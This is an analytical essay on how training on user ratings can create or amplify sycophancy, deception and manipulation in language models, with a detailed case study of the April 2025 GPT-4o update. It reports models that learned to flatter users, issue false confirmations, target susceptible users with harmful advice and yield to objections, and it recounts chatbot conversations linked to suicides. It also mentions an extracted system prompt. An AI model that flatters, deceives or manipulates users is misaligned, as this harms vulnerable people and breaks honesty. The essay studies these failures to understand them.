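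The check supports using simulated buyers to predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so nearly all the preference must have come from something else.

### Biased users and honesty

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, varied the share of bad feedback and tested whether the damage spread beyond the original conversations. GPT-4o-mini played people seeking support from an AI therapist in 50 kinds of situation, such as a recovering alcoholic's temptation to drink. Benign users wanted to get better, while biased users leaned towards the harmful choice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the therapist, and each user rated its replies. The researchers used the 10,000 highest-rated of about 20,000 conversations for supervised fine-tuning. For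 KTO, they added the 10,000 lowest-rated as negative examples.

The model was then tested on DeceptionBench, which compares what a model appears to believe with what it says when it has a reason to deceive. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%.

| Share of biased users | Deception rate, supervised fine-tuning | Deception rate, KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
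| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

The row with no biased users is a better baseline than the model before training, because it includes the effect of training on therapy conversations. Compared with that row, 10% biased users added 2.6 points with supervised fine-tuning and 3.2 with KTO. Hu and colleagues call the increase at 10% noticeable, but their percentages fit a test of roughly 180 questions, on which 2.6 points is about five answers. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the rate was lower at 20% than at 10%. The rise of 8.6 points with only biased users is more convincing.

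The KTO models may also have no control of their own. Their scores for 0% match the supervised ones exactly in every category of deception, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models.

On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, making 5% of the simulated users biased lowered the score for giving correct facts from 47.8 to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO. If these effects are real, feedback on therapy conversations can make a model less honest about unrelated subjects. The effects are much weaker than the changes Williams and colleagues saw in their own environments, perhaps because Hu and colleagues trained for only one round and kept half the conversations instead of the top sixteenth.

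### From simulated users to real ones

In all three experiments, the simulated users reward bad behaviour because the researchers wrote them that way or because a language model happened to prefer it. The experiments can show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how common such feedback is.

Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to good experiences. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does, and that the 2% result means a small minority of gameable users is enough for it to emerge. They expect such a minority because people like validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and often can't see what the chatbot did, and because a few may deliberately reward harmful answers.

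This reply is strongest for the booking environment, because users who can't see an error may reward a false confirmation. It is weaker for therapy, where it depends on how many users would reward encouragement to relapse and how clearly they differ from other users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviours in about 10% of the user discussions it examined, and serious concerns in about 9.5%. Some real users evidently enjoy flattery, but people who discuss it are not a random sample of users, and enjoying praise is different from rewarding dangerous advice.

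Simulated users may also have weaknesses that people lack. In most of the environments that Williams and colleagues built, the same Llama model wrote the replies and rated them, so training could have exploited quirks in that model's ratings. One of the example biographies in El and Zou's paper is of the fictional Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might reduce the harm. They also argue that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping, in which case simulated buyers would closely resemble real ones.

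AI judges make errors in both directions. In some of the therapy tests, GPT-4o-mini counted encouraging a user to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible, which capped measured harm at about 85%. Human checkers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels in El and Zou's experiment, but GPT-4o had missed four of the ten posts they thought encouraged unsafe acts.

The experiments also relied more heavily on user feedback than companies usually do. Except in the tests with added safety data, Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings as the only reward, whereas companies tend to combine ratings with scores for quality and safety. Meta used mixed rewards when it trained a model on real users' heart reactions, and this training made the model say goodbye too often and give less helpful answers. This is evidence that training on real users' feedback can create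 flaws, but Meta's published results don't show whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

A larger model may be better at recognising susceptible users, but its safety training may also be harder to undo. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried optimising over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment used an AI judge in place of users, claim only that training can amplify agreement when the marking instructions describe supportiveness in terms of validation or deference.

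Williams and colleagues say they did not use real people because of cost and ethics, and cite a study in which training on paid raters' judgements had similar effects at lower stakes. They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise user feedback. One involved a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. They suggest that training for engagement could have contributed. However, companion apps also attract lonely people and long, intimate conversations, which could help explain these cases. Comparing Chai's chatbot with and without its reward model, on similar conversations, would help separate the two explanations.

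A company that already collects ratings could run a more decisive experiment without exposing anyone to a harmful model. It would train one copy of a model with its users' real ratings and another without them. Both copies would talk to simulated users, some of them susceptible to manipulation, and people would judge the replies to susceptible users separately from the rest. Using real ratings would test whether actual users reward manipulation strongly enough for a model to learn it. Repeating the experiment with different weights on the ratings would show how heavily the company can weight user feedback before that happens.

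## Judging a failure whose seed was already in the model

When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, its encouragement of theft was almost entirely new. Its agreement with users' politics is harder to classify because training amplified a tendency the model already had. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o presents the same difficulty, since the March version was already sycophantic.

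Suppose a chatbot talks to people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking their doctor. Before feedback training, it encourages them to stop in 1 conversation in 1,000, and afterwards in 60 in 1,000. With 100,000 such conversations a month, that is an increase from 100 to 6,000.

### Cause, content and consequence

Classifying the failure by cause means comparing the chatbot with an otherwise identical one that never had the feedback training, which is also how a created flaw is defined. If nothing else changed the rate, the training created 5,900 of the 6,000 cases, or 98%.

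There is an equally good case for attributing the flaw to pretraining. Suppose the developer had removed every passage of pretraining text in which somebody encourages a patient to give up treatment, and the model had then never done so itself. Feedback training would have had nothing to amplify, and all 6,000 cases would have disappeared. So the pretraining text caused 100% of the flaw and the feedback caused 98%. Both figures are right, because each is the share of cases that would disappear if the developer removed one cause. But the flaw needed both causes, so the figures can't be used to divide up the blame. The percentage also doesn't measure how common the flaw is. Feedback that raised the rate from one in a billion conversations to fifty in a billion would also have created 98% of the flaw, though at 100,000 conversations a month there would be about one case every seventeen years.

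Classifying by content means asking whether the model learned to say anything new. The chatbot could already encourage people to stop their medicine, so on this view release revealed the whole flaw. But a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so by this test training creates almost none of its behaviour, good or bad. A company that defends itself this way can't also claim that training made its chatbot polite. It would help to count a behaviour as already present only if the model produced it at some minimum rate before training, but someone would have to choose the rate and the prompts used to measure it.

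A list of the answers a model can give also omits when it gives them. When 2% of users were gameable, the model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful plans in those users and gave everyone else sound advice. The original model could presumably have written either kind of reply, but it lacked the dangerous part, which was the connection between the kind of reply and the kind of user.

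Classifying by consequence means asking whether the rate rose past a level at which it does unacceptable harm. If the company sets that level at 1 in 100, the medicine example exceeds it, and training created the flaw. But then a flaw that rose from 0.9% to 1.1% would count as created, while one that rose from 1.1% to 50% would count as revealed, because it was already above the level. Setting the level as a number of people doesn't help. If the company would tolerate 500 cases a month, the chatbot exceeds that without any feedback training once it has more than 500,000 such conversations a month. And if the medicine is insulin, one case may be too many, in which case the original chatbot had already exceeded the level.

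The company should decide whether to withdraw the chatbot based on the level of harm, wherever the fault came from. To decide what to change in training, it needs to know what caused the fault. Knowing what the model could already say is less useful, but it helps predict how easily another round of training could bring the fault back. The company is right that its model could already say such things, but 5,900 people a month heard them because of the training.

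### Sycophancy before feedback training

Judging a failure by its cause requires knowing how often the model failed before it was trained on deployment feedback. For sycophancy, researchers have disagreed about that rate for years. Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's largest pretrained PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. That year, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of Perez's test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

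*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* measured sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Training can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy without clearly changing others.

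Yao and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. They compared 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question they measured the model's lead, meaning the log-odds of its own answer over a particular other option. Then they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how much of the lead it removed:

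push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 2 (odds of about 7 to 1) and the user's suggestion pushes by 3, so the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 6 and the push stays at 3, the model keeps its answer, although the user's opinion influences it exactly as much as before. In the real models, training after pretraining made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. A model that rarely switches can therefore still have a strong tendency to defer.

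Every pretrained model in the study already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong about such things. Across ten comparisons of this kind in each model family and dataset, the later models agreed with their pretrained versions in 196 of 200 cases. But some of this deference may be simple priming, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

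The results were different in conversation, where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept their most firmly held ones. The released models gave up over half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from later training. They also conclude that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they measured different things.

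The second half of that conclusion may not hold for other kinds of objection. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training and found that the pretrained versions gave in often. On SycEval, the user disputes a correct answer about mathematics or medicine with increasingly elaborate rebuttals that eventually include citations. The Perez test measures agreement with the user's opinions, and a model with no leaning would score 50%. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for behaviors such as validating the user and accepting a doubtful premise.

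| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
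| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues infer that most sycophancy is in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the score was always at least 85% of its final value. On the Perez test, this comparison overstates the early share a little because it counts up from zero, while neutral is 50%. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after supervised fine-tuning and 43.5 at the end, so it had only 68% of its final leaning by then. Most of the later increase came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which does not reward the model for winning anyone's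 approval.

A larger problem, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that leading chatbots wrote many of the fine-tuning examples after going through preference training themselves. A model can therefore inherit other people's preferences before its own preference training begins. A flaw already present at that stage may still be partly caused by raters, or even by another company's users.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer and followed each answer with objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on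 preference pairs without a separate reward model. The rate before DPO was therefore 38% of the rate after it, compared with 95% on SycEval. This may be because SycEval's rebuttals offer reasons and citations, which already persuaded the model most of the time before DPO.

Among roughly 260,000 training examples, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. But in nearly half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred produced a rate of 0.6%.

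The swap is strong evidence that the labels caused the difference, because only the labels changed while the questions and answers stayed the same. Someone judging by content could correctly reply that OLMo 3 must already have known how to give in, since no example showed giving in, and the 12% confirms this. But the same knowledge was compatible with a final rate of either 35% or 0.6%.

None of these studies measured what ratings from a model's own users would add. The preferences used to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or from a fixed rule about which model wrote the answer. Still, the studies make it unsafe to assume that a chatbot was free of sycophancy before its users began rating it.

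### Traits as directions inside a model

Some researchers have looked for traits inside the model instead of in its answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) showed that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) looked for such directions in early checkpoints of OLMo 3.

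Each checkpoint wrote about a character who had a trait and about one who had its opposite. An AI judge discarded text that was incoherent or failed to show the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity over each set of texts and subtracted one average from the other to get the persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while the model writes is called steering. If the new text shows more of the trait, the vector plays some part in producing it.

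Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. But the vectors changed during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Humour developed much later than the other traits.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that later training draws out traits instead of installing them. The result does show that the model could represent sycophancy long before any feedback training. But a model needs that ability to continue a scene in which a courtier flatters a king, even if it never flatters a user. A vector's strength is also a poor guide to behaviour. In OLMo 3, the DPO stage made the sycophancy vector less effective, but Blank and colleagues found that the same stage more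 than doubled how often the model gave in. Some of the vector's decline may come from the measurement, which counts only the increase in sycophancy over the unsteered model. If that model is already sycophantic, there is less room for an increase.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar for a worse trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. They call this emergent misalignment because training on bad answers in one field had made the model malicious on unrelated subjects.

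To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. This tool breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each. The feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers without the bad training, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

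The feature therefore existed before the model was trained on wrong advice. But GPT-4o stayed well behaved when the researchers trained it on correct advice in the same fields, so the wrong advice caused the misalignment. Judged by its cause, this flaw was created by training, even though its content was already in the model. The existing feature helps explain how little it took to change the model. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, where each answer receives only a single number as feedback, and they suggest that such a sparse signal may work by drawing on a representation the model already has. It also took only 200 harmless examples to undo the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

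In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version of this idea. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. In one demonstration, they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and it continued with a plan to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they think later training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

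Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is. Even a complete version would not rule out feedback training as a cause of the failure, because the training would still select the character. If training on users' ratings selects a flatterer and other rewards would have selected a frank adviser, the ratings caused the flattery.

Researchers have a similar disagreement over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way solved more problems than their pretrained versions on the first attempt, but that the pretrained versions caught up or did better when both had many attempts. This suggested that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. Researchers at Nvidia replied that models trained for longer solved problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Whether a model could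 already produce a solution matters when judging abilities, because an automatic checker can pick the one correct solution out of hundreds. A chatbot's user gets one answer, so making a bad answer more frequent does harm even if the model could always have written it.

### Testing the earlier model

If the company kept the model from before feedback training, it can measure the earlier rate directly. In the medicine example, staff would collect realistic messages from people who want to stop treatment, run each through the earlier model many times, and count the answers that encourage stopping.

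Finding no cases puts a limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the company finds no cases in 3,000 samples, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would need 3 million samples, also with no cases. Finding three cases in 3,000 would show that the behaviour was there before, but the 95% interval for its rate would be 0.02% to 0.29%. If the rate is now 6%, it has grown by a factor of about 20 to 290.

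The limit applies only to the mixture of prompts in the sample. Suppose one message in fifty is of the kind that can set off the behaviour. A sample of 3,000 will contain only about 60 of these, and finding no case among them limits the rate for such messages to about 5%. An imperfect judge also weakens the result. If it misses half of the bad answers, the overall limit rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Even if the limit is low, training could still make the behaviour common. In the example of seven rounds of training, a behaviour rose from 0.1% to just over 50%. At the same optimisation pressure per round, a behaviour that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, would reach that level in fourteen rounds, only twice as many.

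Light prompting is an easier way to look for a rare tendency. Staff might tell the earlier model only to be supportive and see whether it starts encouraging people to stop their medicine. If it does, the behaviour is probably easy to bring out, and ratings that reward supportiveness could have the same effect. If it does so only when told to play a reckless doctor, the test shows little beyond its ability to write such a character. Either way, the company needs a control prompt of similar length and wording, since merely mentioning an option influenced the models that Yao and colleagues tested. A failed prompt doesn't prove that the trait is missing, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted effective vectors from checkpoints that seldom expressed the target trait when prompted to.

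Comparing successive checkpoints shows at which stage the rate rose, if every version gets the same prompts and judge. Versions that have only been pretrained are hard to include because they often produce malformed text. Yao and colleagues had to leave the pretrained OLMo-2 out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter, which could have been miscounted as perfect resistance to pressure. Small rises are also easy to miss. If the rate goes from 0.1% to 0.27% in one round, 3,000 samples from each version will contain about 3 cases and 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting the rise with 80% probability would take about 10,000 samples from each version.

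Even a clear rise shows only the training stage at which the failure increased. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the Tülu 3 checkpoint that gave in most readily was the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced the tendency in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo-2, so the effect of a stage can't be inferred from its name. If a company added users' ratings, new example answers and a different quality score in the same round, only an ablation run without the ratings can show how much of the rise the ratings caused.

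## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a worked case

OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o at once in April 2025, and neither of its two published accounts of the update includes an ablation that leaves out the users' ratings. The available evidence about what caused the flattery is therefore less direct. OpenAI wrote both accounts within days of withdrawing the update. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an investigation in the *New York Times* based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous.

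### From many candidates to HH

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, using slightly different training recipes meant to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

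Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

HH also went through what the company calls a vibe check, in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to it. The team thought it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in extravagant terms. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

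OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Its other offline evaluations generally looked good. In the longer of its two accounts, dated 2 May, OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because it felt wrong to some expert testers. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well.

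The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. HH was in general use for about five days at most.

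Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG, released in late March. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, instead names a version from November 2024. GG is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and the reporters say it went back no further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

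### What OpenAI said had changed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its fuller account of 2 May said that the update had included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among them an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

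OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how the other changes weakened it. Part of the explanation may be that giving weight to users' ratings left less for the primary signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has all the weight and scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one. The company then gives 20% of the weight to users' ratings. Even if users rate the two answers equally, the candid answer's advantage falls to 0.24, which is 80% of 0.30. If users rate the flattering answer 0.50 higher, the advantage falls by another 0.10, to 0.14.

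Training on this reward would still favour candour. Suppose the memory changes and the fresher data each help flattery by the equivalent of 0.08. Either one alone would leave candour ahead by 0.22, and both together by 0.14. Adding the ratings as well brings candour's advantage to −0.02, and training begins to favour flattery. An engineer who tested the three changes one at a time would have found candour ahead every time. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually.

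In this example, the ratings created the switch to flattery, because candour would have stayed ahead without them. But candour would also have stayed ahead without the memory changes or without the fresher data. OpenAI's theory that several changes combined to cause the flattery is therefore compatible with its teams' conclusion, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two explanations suggest different precautions, however. If the weight on ratings was the whole problem, lowering it is enough. If the ratings only removed most of candour's lead, a later change to something else could bring the flattery back even if the weight on ratings stays the same.

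Thumbs-up data may not have been new in April. OpenAI called the reward signal additional in its May account, but in its first account it described teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as routine. Earlier versions may have used the ratings in another way, such as to choose training examples. OpenAI also called its May explanation an "early assessment" and hedged most of its causal claims with "may have", "likely" or "we believe".

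The system prompt could also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's hidden instructions, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If that line was new in April, some of the extra flattery may not have come from training. But Pliny compared HH's prompt with the different one used after the rollback, not with the one GG had used in March, so the leak does not show that the line was new. OpenAI's first remedy was a revised prompt, but that does not show the line was new either, since a prompt can reduce flattery that came from training.

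### What HH inherited

Altman's complaint about sycophancy covered "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. In March, before HH, he and other leaders also received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to behaviour that it "hadn't seen before". A reward signal added in April can't have caused conversations that people were describing in March.

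Earlier training on user feedback may still have caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that a shift towards relying on such feedback contributed to it. People involved in the training told them that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices. OpenAI internally called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using them in later updates.

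Users seem to have rewarded answers mostly for their manner. Schechner and colleagues report that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. This does not prove that people were choosing to be flattered, because an unbiased rater could also prefer a clearer or warmer answer that contains no flattery. But it does mean GG is a poor substitute for a model that never learned from users.

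The four versions in this table show why that matters. The rates are invented.

| Version of GPT-4o | Flattering answers (invented) | Is the version known to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| GG's recipe without any training on users' reactions | 4% | No |
| GG, released in March | 10% | Yes |
| HH's recipe without the new rating signal | 12% | No |
| HH, released in April | 25% | Yes |

With these numbers, the new rating signal created 13 of HH's 25 points, and the other April changes created 2. The remaining 10 were already present in GG. Users' earlier reactions had created 6 of those 10, assuming that the first two versions do not differ in any other way. That leaves 6 of the 25 points that did not come from user feedback, 4 from GG and 2 from the other April changes.

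Going back to GG would have cut the rate from 25% to 10%. A company that measured only those two versions could conclude that it had removed the effect of user feedback and that the remaining 10% was how language models behave. The real figures could be very different. Pretrained models already defer to opinions in a prompt, so the first row might be much higher than 4%. If GPT-4o's example answers came partly from older models that had learned from users, the version in that row would also be hard to build.

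### The decision to release it

Users' reactions influenced HH through both its training and the choice to release it. Choosing from a handful of candidates could not have created a strong habit of flattery that none of them had, but it could have determined whether a flattering candidate reached the public. How much the choice mattered depends on how flattering the other finalists were, which OpenAI has not said. If every finalist was trained with the new rating signal, choosing another one might not have helped much.

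OpenAI could also have released none of them. By its own account, the testers' unease was a reason to wait, and it went ahead because of good results from users. Without those results, it would probably have kept GG for longer. The launch decision therefore accounts for all of the difference between GG and HH that the public experienced, and the rating signal may account for most of it. The two effects overlap because removing either cause could have spared users most of the extra flattery.

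Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on return visits, as Chai did with its chatbots. Staff did consider return visits when choosing among candidate models. That was still enough to favour a clingy model, because a version that prolongs conversations and makes people feel understood is likely to bring users back each day. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

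OpenAI had reason to doubt that because of research it had carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, so the study does not show that heavy use harmed them. But if the heaviest users are on average the worst off, OpenAI can't treat a rise in return visits as good news by itself.

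The two sources disagree about how clearly staff warned of the problem. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a channel created to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion happened outside the formal review. If the employees are right, though, specialists had seen HH's flattery before release, and the company gave more weight to the metrics.

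### What the public noticed

Wide release did reveal how bad the flattery looked once people compared the answers they got. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant may be pleased and even believe it. The same praise is embarrassing when ChatGPT gives it to everybody, including people who are joking. An A/B test that asks users about their own answers would miss this. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

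The A/B test may have judged the average user correctly, despite the reaction to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the early complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who were probably better informed and more suspicious of flattery than most. OpenAI has not published HH's ratings or return rates from after its release. Perhaps most people went on liking it, in which case a company that judged models only by average approval would have kept it.

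Users' preference for HH also doesn't prove that they liked being flattered. HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, and Altman claimed it was more intelligent too, so people may have been choosing better answers that happened to come with too much praise. To separate the two, OpenAI could have removed the praise from HH's answers and shown users both versions.

### Harms to users

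The most serious accusations against ChatGPT mainly concern versions of GPT-4o other than HH, the April 2025 update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Many of the conversations went on for weeks or months, but HH was available for only a few days.

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to the reporters, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and near the end it gave him instructions for a suicide method. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The conversations began weeks before HH's release, so the reward signal added in April can't explain how they started.

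Other cases cover even longer periods. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes a suit over the death of Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, in July 2025. According to the complaint, she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times, starting in January 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. In The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former partner's delusions over several months. She urged him to stop using it in July 2025, well after the rollback.

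These cases may still involve flaws created by training on user feedback, because OpenAI had relied on users' choices since before GPT-4o's release. Showing that would require testing the first version in the table, which was not trained on user feedback, in the same kinds of conversation. Counting cases by model does not help much. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for over a year, so it would appear in many of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

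After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been ill whatever chatbot they used, and there is no matching estimate for March or April, so we can't tell from these figures whether HH or GG made anyone worse.

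### GPT-5 and the return of user signals

GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI meant it to replace GPT-4o entirely, but users protested. Many complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users. The protests were also deployment feedback, but they reached OpenAI's staff without passing through a reward model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

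A model can be warm without being sycophantic, for instance by telling someone gently that their business plan will fail. Users who ask for warmth may want only that. But both qualities can earn a thumbs-up, so a company that tries to restore warmth using user reactions may also restore sycophancy.

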